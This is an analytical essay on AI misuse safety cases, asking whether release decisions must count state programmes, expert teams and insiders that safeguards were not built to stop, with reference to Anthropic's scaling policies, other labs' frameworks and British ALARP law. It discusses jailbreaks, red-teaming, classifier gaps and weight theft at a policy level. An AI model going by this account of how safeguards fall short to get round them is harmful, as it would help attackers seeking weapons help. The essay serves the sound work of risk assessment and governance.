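# Whether deployment decisions must count AI misuse risks that safeguards were not built to stop

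## How a misuse safety argument leaves some attackers out

Large AI models can give skilled help with virology, chemistry and computer security, and some people who ask for it may intend harm. Before each release, a model's developer has to decide whether the risk of misuse is low enough. Until 2025, the leading companies justified release by saying that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Then, according to the AI Lab Watch post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. After that, the case for release rested on safeguards, the measures that keep users from getting harmful help from a model. That case left open how the release decision should account for states and anyone else the developers did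 not have in mind when they designed the safeguards.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set of safeguards. Its imaginary developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate programs, called classifiers, to screen each request and answer. The developer also checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It pays for reports of jailbreaks, prompting tricks that get a model to drop its restrictions, and retrains against them every 24 hours. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) treats protection against model theft separately from safeguards like these. Someone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it with no safeguards.

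Safeguards alone do not show that a release is safe. To show this, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace it to accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, after which critics doubted that following design rules was enough. By convention, the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise. The developer must also state the argument's scope, partly so that governments and other companies can address risks outside it.

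A misuse safety argument can limit its scope to certain attacker classes, which are groups of possible misusers defined by skill, money and backing, such as lone novices, organised groups or state programmes. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a five-level scale that RAND, an American research organisation, drew up for people who might try to steal a model. The second level is a single security professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000, and the fifth is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable cyber institutions. Developers are mostly vaguer. Zhang reviewed the safety policies that twelve of them had published by April 2026. Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, and Amazon described "a non-subject matter expert" for biological and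 similar weapons. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker, so an outsider reading their policies cannot tell which attackers they planned for or left out.

There are decent reasons to leave some attackers out of the argument. One is that safeguards are hard to test against the most capable attackers. The developer in the example tests its safeguards by hiring a red team to break them, and the result is a cautious estimate only if the red team is at least as skilled and well equipped as the real attackers. A company can hire people who are better at jailbreaking than a lone amateur, but it can hardly hire people who outclass a national intelligence service. Another reason is that states are few and already have experts, whereas amateurs are many, and a model that makes weapons accessible to them could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

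Neither reason shows that the stronger attackers pose no risk. Residual risk is the risk from every class of attacker that remains once all safeguards are in place, so it includes the risk from attackers the developer does not claim to stop, even if no one has estimated that risk.

### The claims in the example safety case

Clymer and colleagues present their argument as a tree of numbered claims. The top claim, C0, covers a whole class of large-scale harm, which they call X. The developer then picks one route to that harm, pathway Y, and tests the safeguards on it.

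| Claim | Content | Attackers concerned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise risk in class X above a threshold T | Anyone | C1, C2 and C3 together |
| C1 | Only pathway Y matters | Everyone except novices | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| C2 | Risk through pathway Y stays below T while safeguards and procedures hold | Novices | Red-teaming, a separate test of account bans, a quantitative risk model, a promise to correct problems within a month |
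| C3 | The safeguards stay in place | Anyone who might remove them | The developer's procedures, and a judgment that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them |

To support C2, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and the red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many requests each red-team member gets through in a given time and adds a penalty for the accounts that would have been lost to bans. It then estimates how many would-be attackers would persist given that much effort, and how often they would succeed. The final figure is uplift, the increase in risk from attackers having the model.

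By definition, the argument covers only novices. A novice, also called a "lone wolf", is an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt is defined as a novice spending more than two weeks on the project. The bounty is limited in the same way. The developer buys jailbreaks on the black market only when the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay, so a jailbreak priced at $200,000 remains available to anyone who can afford it.

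This definition excludes far more people than those in state programmes. For example, it excludes a trained virologist working alone and a sect of a dozen amateurs with half a million dollars.

C1 has to cover all of these attackers. The paper's opening outline states it as the claim that the assistant cannot pose risks in class X "aside from helping novice actors" along pathway Y. This is a factual claim that the model would give virologists, sects and states nothing that matters, even with its safeguards off. If the claim is false, C0 fails, however well the safeguards hold against novices. Excluding stronger attackers therefore needs its own evidence, which the developer must supply because a reviewer presumes the system is unsafe.

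C1 has only one line of evidence, which is expert assessment of the results of dangerous capability evaluations (tests of what the model can do). This brevity is understandable, because the paper is a template, its subject is safeguards, and the authors call their own risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. But a real developer who follows the template has to provide that evidence, which is hard to do.

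To support C1, a developer would need tests showing that experts do no better with the model than without it, across every route to the harm that they might take. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. The trial is strong evidence about novices but weak evidence about a team with doctorates. Zhang also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that clearly ruling this out might soon be impossible with current methods. A developer in that position cannot assert C1 for those weapons.

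The argument also has a logical gap under one of its two wordings. In the opening outline, Clymer and colleagues use C1 to rule out any risk outside the novice pathway. In the full version, they write only that nothing outside pathway Y can push risk above the threshold, T. Under that weaker wording, novices and everyone else could each add slightly less than T. C1 and C2 would then both be true, but C0 would be false because the combined risk could exceed T.

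The method may also be least suited to the excluded attackers. According to the paper that describes it, such a safety case is difficult to justify where a few requests are enough to cause significant harm. An amateur needs help at every step for weeks or months, which gives the safeguards many chances to catch him, but a specialist team stuck on a single step might need only a few answers.

### The exclusions in Anthropic's security standard

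Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a similar distinction in a policy that it applied to a real release. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, requires a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) once a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections consist of a Deployment Standard, which covers use of the product, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the model's weights.

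The Security Standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees and state-sponsored programmes that target many organisations. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic in particular and roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. The stated reason, which has the same form as C1, is that further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm.

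Anthropic attached a test to that sentence. Before releasing a model under ASL-3, it had to check that the model fell well short of the next threshold, which is giving substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, states that Anthropic made this check and that the model did not need the higher level of protection.

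Insiders are the more contested case. In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" out of scope, and version 2.1 kept that exclusion. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, defined as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic explains in its changelog that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. It adds that the few employees capable of stealing the weights do not change the risk much, and that the scenarios it fears from the automation of AI research, the other capability that triggers the standard, mostly do not involve theft.

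The AI Lab Watch post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls this exclusion "dubious". The definition probably covers many employees, and an outsider who hacks one of them gains that employee's access, so weak protection against insiders also leaves a company exposed to many outsiders. The post also presumes that Anthropic changed the rule because it could not meet the old one. The timing is consistent with that motive, since the company activated ASL-3 that same month, but the published documents neither confirm nor refute it.

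A footnote to the same post raises what seems to be the more serious objection. A sophisticated thief may sell the weights, publish them or store them carelessly, and then people far less capable than the thief have the model with no safeguards. Anthropic's reason for leaving targeted state attacks out of scope concerns what the state itself could do with the model. Even if that reason is correct, it does not address this risk, because a model that adds nothing to a state's arsenal might add a great deal to a terrorist group's. The changelog's remark that theft is the less likely route is relevant, though Anthropic gave no probability.

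These exclusions concern only theft. A foreign agent who opens an ordinary Claude account meets the same classifiers as any other customer, but Anthropic designed those classifiers around the weaker attacker. Anthropic says its ASL-3 deployment measures aim to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably unlock long chains of weapons-related help, and do not aim to defend against narrower ones. That focus makes sense against someone who needs guidance from beginning to end, but it is less reassuring against the specialist team with one missing step. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy with a rewrite in February 2026.

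### Three scopes

Both examples involve three scopes that are easy to run together:

1. whom the developer built the safeguards to stop;
2. whom the safety case covers;
3. whom the release decision counts.

Clymer and colleagues' safeguards are aimed at novices, but their safety case covers all attackers and relies on C1 to connect the two. They would deploy only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. The estimate comes from a quantitative model that includes only novices, so in practice the decision leaves out the risk from other attackers, and C1 is the only justification for doing so.

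Anthropic built its safeguards mainly against non-state attackers, but its 2025 policy also required the company to check how much a model would help a state programme before releasing it under those safeguards. The check was pass or fail, so any help a state might get from a model well below the threshold did not count against release.

The AI Security Institute advises developers to state which attackers they have considered and what they have assumed. This usefully makes the first scope visible, but it does not settle the third. A developer may exclude an attacker because the model would not help him or because the safeguards could not stop him, and "out of scope" could mean either. A narrow release decision leaves out no risk if the model would not help him, but if it would, the decision leaves out harm that is part of the residual risk. The question is whether the third scope may be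 as narrow as the first when C1 is false or has not been properly checked.

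## Which attackers a limit on total risk counts

The rule a developer uses to accept risk determines whether its release decision may leave out some attackers. A total-risk criterion accepts a deployment only if the sum of its risks from all sources stays below a limit. Claim C0 in the example safety case applies this kind of criterion to one class of harm. It sets a limit, T, but does not specify attackers, so a developer that adopts it commits to counting all of them, including those its safeguards were not designed to stop.

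### The uplift formula

Clymer and colleagues put numbers on C0 by estimating expected harm per year, for example in deaths or in money, for two worlds. In one, the developer has released the assistant with its safeguards on. In the other, it has not released the assistant at all. Uplift, U, is the difference in risk, R:

> U = R(with the model) − R(without the model)

Each R is a product of three quantities:

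> R = a × D × P

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and P is the chance that an attempt succeeds. P depends on how long attackers persist. Experts therefore estimate a curve p(t), the chance of success for someone who puts time t into the project, and a distribution f(t) of how much time attackers are willing to put in. P is the average of the curve over that distribution:

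> P = ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The authors keep a and D the same in both worlds, so the model can add risk only by changing p(t). The formula then reduces to:

> U = a × D × (P with the model − P without it)

Safeguards stretch the curve by making answers take longer to get. Suppose an attacker would need ten days to put 100 questions to an unguarded model, and the red team's results suggest that getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 30 days. His chance of success on day 40 is then what it would have been on day 10 without safeguards. Many attackers will have given up by day 40, so P falls.

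The paper's equation for the world without the model appears to use the wrong success curve. It uses the curve for the unguarded model instead of the one for attackers with no model, which is defined just above the equation. As written, the equation would compare the guarded model with the unguarded one, so uplift could never rise above zero.

Clymer and colleagues apply the formula to novices, but it works for any group. Each attacker class has its own number of attempts, damage and chance of success, and total uplift is the sum over classes:

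> Total U = U(novices) + U(organised groups) + U(state programmes) + …

Some of the paper's simplifications no longer hold when the formula covers stronger attackers. A state programme might be able to make a weapon without the model and use the model to make a worse one, which raises D but doesn't change P. An organised group that had dismissed the idea of making a weapon might start work because the model makes it look feasible, which raises a. The classes of attacker can also affect one another. For example, if a state steals the model's weights and lets them leak, the novices' term rises as well.

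### A worked example

Take a developer that will accept at most 10 extra expected deaths a year from a release. All the numbers here are invented.

| Attacker class | Extra expected deaths a year, case A | Extra expected deaths a year, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, after safeguards | 1 | 1 |
| Organised groups | 4 | 4 |
| State programmes | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 7 |
| Result against a limit of 10 | Fails | Passes |

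A safety case that covers only novices gives a figure of 1, a tenth of the limit, and passes in both cases. In case A, the true total is 17, so the release should fail. Better novice safeguards would not change that, because even perfect ones would leave a total of 16. In case B, the safeguards and red-team results are the same, but the release passes because the untested attackers add less risk.

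In the example, novices and organised groups use up 5 of the 10, so the developer only has to show that state programmes gain less than 5. It does not have to know whether the figure is 1 or 3.

A small class of attackers can account for most of the total risk because expected deaths depend on both the chance of an attack and the number of people it would kill. Twelve expected deaths a year could mean a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1.2 million people. A programme with trained staff and proper laboratories might do that much damage, so slightly improving its odds can add more risk than greatly improving the odds of an amateur who would almost certainly fail anyway. But states can also add very little to the total. A state gains nothing if it can already do everything the model would help with, and it may never attack if it fears retaliation, though either argument needs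 evidence.

### Objections to counting every attacker

The argument for counting excluded attackers is that the limit applies to all the harm the deployment adds. If a state programme does more harm because it has the model, the deployment has added that harm. Narrowing the scope of the safety case changes what the developer has evidence about, but doesn't affect what the state can do. A developer can properly leave a class of attackers out of the total only if C1 holds for that class, so that its contribution is close to zero.

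This argument follows almost by definition from a limit on total risk, so it applies only to developers that have accepted one. Someone who wants to exclude state attackers will therefore object to the limit itself.

One objection is that the risk from states is too uncertain to count. State weapons programmes are secret and few, and nobody has a record of AI-assisted attacks from which to estimate a rate. Still, several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes, according to the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites. We can only guess how often they would use such weapons and how much a model would help them.

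But leaving the term out amounts to guessing that it is zero. Suppose the developer in the example thinks cases A and B are equally likely. The states' expected contribution is then 7, the average of 2 and 12, and the total is 12, which fails. A limit on expected harm therefore includes a class of attackers even when its contribution is uncertain.

The figure for the tested class is also less reliable than it looks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's contractor traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. A red team that tested only the working classifiers would have missed this gap. Webull reported that Anthropic found no evidence of misuse.

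The objection is right that a single sum can depend on one bad guess, and that a company with a launch date may prefer the guess that keeps the total under the limit. Clymer and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, that very cautious estimates end up "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. A developer could sensibly respond to this uncertainty by giving ranges, or by using words such as "low" and "moderate" instead of numbers. Either approach can cover state attackers as easily as novices.

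Another objection is that a developer is free to set a separate limit for each pathway to harm. That is true, and separate limits are useful in practice because engineers can see which safeguard to fix. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires acceptance criteria for each serious risk a company identifies.

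Separate limits have the same problem as the weaker wording of C1, because the risks they allow add up. If the developer in the example allowed each class 10 expected deaths and state programmes stood at 8, every class would pass and the total would be 13. To keep the total under 10, the developer would have to divide the 10 among the classes, with perhaps 2 for novices, 3 for organised groups and 5 for states. A class with no limit could add any number of expected deaths without breaking a limit. So a developer may use pathway limits and ignore states, but it cannot cite those limits as evidence that the release is safe overall.

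### Absolute and marginal risk

The most influential objection in company policy is that only marginal risk matters. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world in which rival models are already available, whereas absolute risk is the risk the model poses by itself. If a competitor sells a model that gives attackers the same help, withholding this one prevents no attacks and deprives legitimate users of its benefits.

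The uplift formula can measure either kind of risk, depending on what the world "without the model" contains. U is close to absolute risk if that world contains no comparable AI, and is marginal risk if it contains every rival's latest product. Clymer and colleagues specify only that the assistant is not deployed in this world, so two developers could follow their method correctly and get very different answers.

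The marginal view gives no reason to drop an attacker class, even though it is hard to fault as an account of what one release changes. The developer still has to add up the risk from every class, now against a different baseline, and rival models may reduce the added risk far more for one class than for another. In case A, where the total is 17, suppose a rival's model matches the developer's on amateur-level questions but is much worse at specialist research. Novices gain nothing new from the release, but organised groups might still add 3 and state programmes the full 12, for a marginal total of 15, which still exceeds the limit. If the developer compared the two models only on tests of help to novices, it would find them equal and wrongly conclude that its release added no risk.

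A baseline that moves with the market can also hide the risk from a class of attackers, but more gradually. Suppose four models are released in turn, and each adds 3 expected deaths a year from state programmes to what the previous models made possible. Each release passes a marginal limit of 10, but together they add 12. A baseline fixed at a past date prevents this. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, uses a fixed baseline for its threshold on novel weapons, which compares against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

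The same threshold has a different baseline problem, because it concerns models that can substitute for scarce human experts, the few hundred or so people in the world whose skills a team would otherwise have to recruit. A state that already employs such experts cannot gain from that substitution, but the model could still help it work faster, fail less often or run more projects at once. Those gains would raise the state's term in the formula without bringing the model any closer to the threshold.

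Developers may also disagree about which outside risks they can take as given. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Rival models that anyone can download will stay available whatever Anthropic does. A rival's next product is less certain, because the rival's decision may depend on Anthropic's. If five companies each justify a release by pointing to the other four, all five release their models and none of them counts the absolute risk.

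### How other developers and the EU word their criteria

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds by the skill of the person the model helps. A model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. It has "Critical" capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human help. A model that only made trained experts quicker at producing known weapons would fit neither description.

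OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that reaches "High". The requirement does not specify a type of attacker, so on its face it covers state attackers. Under the framework's marginal-risk rule, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully and remains more protective than the rival.

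The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the wording of the uplift formula. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse concerns additional expected harm on a severe scale, but it counts only attackers with low to medium resources. Help that only a well-funded state programme could exploit would not reach this threshold, however many expected deaths it added.

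Meta's February 2025 framework covered skilled attackers as well as unskilled ones, since one of its biological scenarios involved highly skilled people and high-impact weapons. Its restriction came from the baseline, because Meta reserved its most serious rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A capability available elsewhere would not receive that rating, whoever used it. Version 2 of the framework names both state and non-state actors.

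The EU Code comes closest to an official total-risk criterion. Companies that sign it must decide in advance what makes each serious risk acceptable, normally by defining tiers of model capability, and must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. They may go ahead only if they find both each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The Code's description of weapons risk includes making attacks easier for malicious actors and increasing their impact, and the wording about impact plainly fits a capable state. Companies must specify which attackers their security against model theft should withstand, but the Code contains no similar permission to choose which attackers count when judging whether a risk is acceptable.

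The Code's weakness is that each company writes its own risk tiers. A signatory could define every biological tier by what novices can do, find that its model falls in an acceptable tier, and declare the overall risk acceptable on that basis. The Code requires the company to justify its criteria, so a regulator could ask why the tiers leave out state attackers, but it doesn't specify what answer would be good enough.

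### What Anthropic's policy counts

Anthropic used to have something closer to a fixed limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy listed the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic now describes the old approach as a commitment to make its models' absolute risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It ended that commitment in the February 2026 rewrite, on the grounds that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

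The current policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do on its own. Apart from promising to delay in a few defined situations, Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

| Capability threshold | Whom a developer's safety argument should cover, under the industry recommendations | What Anthropic plans to do by itself |
|---|---|---|
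| Known chemical or biological weapons, with help to people who have basic technical training | Individual users and relatively small teams, whether they use the product or steal the model | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections; it expects to meet the recommendation |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons, with help to well-resourced teams | Threat actors in general, including well-funded and well-staffed ones | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
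| AI systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects | The AI systems themselves | Report on their capabilities, tendencies and monitoring; it expects to meet the recommendation |
| Automated research in fields such as weapons development and AI | Every user or team, including those with the backing of leading states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Research on security, closer monitoring, alignment tests and stronger red-teaming; it offers no guarantee |

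For known weapons, the recommended argument does not cover states. That is reasonable if states can make such weapons without help, although the policy does not say so. For novel weapons, the recommendation covers every attacker, including well-funded ones, but Anthropic's own plan is more modest. In the rows on known weapons and sabotage, the company says it expects to meet the recommendation, but it makes no such statement in the row on novel weapons.

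The novel-weapons row also exempts some attackers, because the recommended level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible governance regime" that enforces the industry recommendations. In the row on automated research, which has the same exemption, parties to such a regime also need not treat one another as threats to their models' weights. For example, if several governments enforced strict AI safety rules and could verify one another's compliance, a developer in one country would not have to defend against theft by the others.

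The exemption leaves out an attacker because an international regime is supposed to restrain him. It currently covers nobody, since no such regime exists. Even if one did, it would bind governments on AI safety, and a government could obey all its rules while running a secret biological programme. The exemption also applies only to how strong the security must be, so the recommendation still calls for an argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

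No numerical limit governs the release decision. In its regular public risk reports, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after protections, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. These assessments should include harm by excluded attackers. It is less clear whether that harm could ever stop a release, because the policy does not specify how heavily to weigh risks against benefits. ALARP, by comparison, requires a duty-holder to keep reducing risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate.

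Anthropic places conditions on marginal arguments. It must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must describe how its capabilities and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

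These conditions make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use a competitor's carelessness as an excuse. But they do not require it to compare models separately for each class of attacker, so Anthropic could find the models equal on novice tests and still miss a large difference in how much they would help a state.

### How Anthropic judged its 2026 models

Anthropic's policy deals most directly with strong attackers in CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes, whereas the next threshold in the 2025 policy concerned state programmes. A model crosses CB-2 if such a team could use the model to design and deploy a new weapon, from beginning to end, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. The weapon must have the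 potential to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026 to match the danger it had in mind more closely. The commentator Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version considers only whether a model could substitute for scarce experts and ignores other ways it could help. His objection is sound under the uplift formula, which counts anything that raises the chance of success, including simply speeding up the work of experts the team already has.

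The revision mattered almost at once. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share weights, reported that the model fell short of CB-2, but that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is for vetted partners.

The strongest evidence of danger came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.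 Six teams are far too few to measure the effect precisely, but the result suggests that the model can make up for much of a team's missing expertise, which is close to what CB-2 describes.

Anthropic nevertheless put Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold because it was weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious errors. The company also concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". In the formula, P rises for strong attackers, so their uplift is above zero. Mythos 5 therefore adds risk even though Anthropic judged that it did not cross CB-2.

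After the verdict, Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 that block advanced biological research and pass such requests to an older model, and it began offering the blocked abilities to vetted users. It also acknowledged that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unguarded model, for instance by stealing the weights. It rated the resulting catastrophic risk as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". This rating describes total risk in words, and it includes attackers whom the safeguards would probably not stop.

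Anthropic did not think that such states were making these attempts a priority, or that they were more likely to gain access to Mythos 5 than to other models on the market. That comparison covers only the likelihood of access, but expected harm also depends on what a state could do with the model. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, so its theft could do more harm than the theft of a weaker model even if both were equally likely.

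In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 placed that model below CB-2 as well. In a similar exercise with five biologists, the specialist teams did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Anthropic cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It was somewhat uncertain of this verdict and kept the same extra biological safeguards. MCNAIR's outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes how heavily the assessment depends on exercises that take many hours of human work. Such exercises are slow to repeat and tend to have few participants.

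Mythos 5.2 got the same verdict in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another 16-hour exercise, in which 13 of 16 participants on one task and 14 of 16 on the other thought they could not have finished without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the threshold, but he complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have put it above the threshold, and he doubts that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Without that score, outsiders also cannot tell how much extra help to well-resourced attackers Anthropic would accept before changing its decision.

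## What "as low as reasonably practicable" asks about excluded attackers

Under a limit on total risk, a developer has no reason to make its model safer once the total is below the limit. British safety law usually requires more. Under the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, whoever holds a safety duty must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A developer that followed this principle would have to find out whether it could reduce the help its model gives excluded attackers without such a disproportionate cost, even if total risk was already under the limit.

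### The Edwards case

In the leading case, Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its wall fell and killed him. The wall had no timber or lining to support it. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a note on the case, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. An owner that failed to do so was liable in civil law unless it proved that securing them had not been reasonably practicable.

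In the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

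The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, still applies this test, which is deliberately weighted toward taking precautions. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a precaution if the benefits exceed the costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that under ALARP the company must adopt it unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits, so it may have to spend more on a precaution than the precaution is worth. It would obviously be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

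The burden of proof is on the duty-holder, so gaps in its evidence count against it. A developer that has never examined what state programmes could do with its model cannot show that a precaution against them would cost too much. The developer doesn't always need a precise estimate, since HSE accepts common sense and professional judgement in many cases, but HSE expects a more rigorous argument where the initial risk is higher.

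### The three regions of risk

ALARP matters most in the middle region of a risk scheme that began with nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended guidelines on tolerable risk, which HSE (1988) published. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to other hazards and divided risks into three regions.

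| Region | Treatment | Guideline for one person's yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, or intolerable | The activity must become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public |
| Tolerable | People put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that it is ALARP | Between the other two |
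| Broadly acceptable | HSE does not usually ask for more, though the duty to take reasonably practicable steps remains | Below 1 in a million |

These individual limits would allow almost any misuse of AI, because a catastrophe could strike anyone in the world, which makes the risk to each person tiny. A yearly risk of one in a million for each of eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths a year. By that standard, the 12 expected deaths from state programmes in the earlier invented example would be trivial.

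HSE recognises that small individual risks can add up to an unacceptable total, so it has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Scaling that limit in proportion to an attack that kills 1.2 million would make the attack intolerable above one in 120 million a year. The one-in-100,000 chance that could account for those 12 deaths would be 1,200 times that limit.

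That calculation is only a rough illustration. HSE based the criterion on industrial installations at Canvey Island, and warns that it may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. HSE also thinks that society rejects some hazards, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. Anyone applying the scheme to AI misuse would have to decide where the unacceptable region begins, and answers based on the existing numbers range from trivial to excessive.

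### Which risks a duty-holder must count

HSE limits the risks that a duty-holder has to consider, and a developer hoping to leave out state attackers might cite these limits in support. HSE's guidelines for inspectors date from 2001. It is reviewing them but doesn't intend to change the principles behind the three regions (HSE, 2025).

Under the rule on control, a duty-holder must count only risks that it can control, or whose consequences it can mitigate, through the way it runs its business. HSE includes risks from outside events that the duty-holder cannot prevent but whose effects it can reduce. A developer can't stop a foreign government from wanting a biological weapon, but it controls much of the uplift its model would provide, because it decides what the model learns, who gets an account and how well it protects the weights.

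A developer's control also changes over time. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can close a suspicious account months after release, but it can do very little once it publishes the weights or a thief takes them. It therefore has to take precautions against those losses of control before they happen.

The best support for leaving state attackers out is HSE's example of railway fares. HSE would not expect a railway operator to consider whether higher fares might lead passengers to travel by car, which is more dangerous. The fare is only one of many influences on how people travel, and the operator could not realistically estimate the overall effect. HSE considers this properly a matter for government. A developer might argue that a state's decision to attack depends on just as many things outside the developer's control.

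But the passengers in the fares example come to harm in cars the railway doesn't run, whereas an attacker who misuses a model does harm with the developer's own product. The example is closer to an attacker who is turned away and goes to a rival. It suggests that a developer shouldn't skip identity checks on a mere guess that rejected customers would find what they wanted elsewhere. If the developer had good evidence that they would, the checks would prevent fewer deaths, and it could fairly take that into account.

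HSE expects duty-holders to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, including foreseeable behaviour. That covers a building collapsing during demolition, for example, but not the collapse of a well-built, well-maintained one. Foreseeability gives developers an even weaker reason to ignore state misuse, because they list state programmes in their own policies among the attackers they have excluded.

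They might instead say that such an attack is too unlikely to consider. For HSE, whether a hazard is too unlikely to consider depends on its consequences. It thinks major hazard industries should consider a severe earthquake, though one is very unlikely in Britain, because it could set off an even greater catastrophe. A state's use of AI to make a more lethal pathogen may be similarly rare and similarly serious. The rule is more useful for dismissing routes to harm that no one has any reason to expect.

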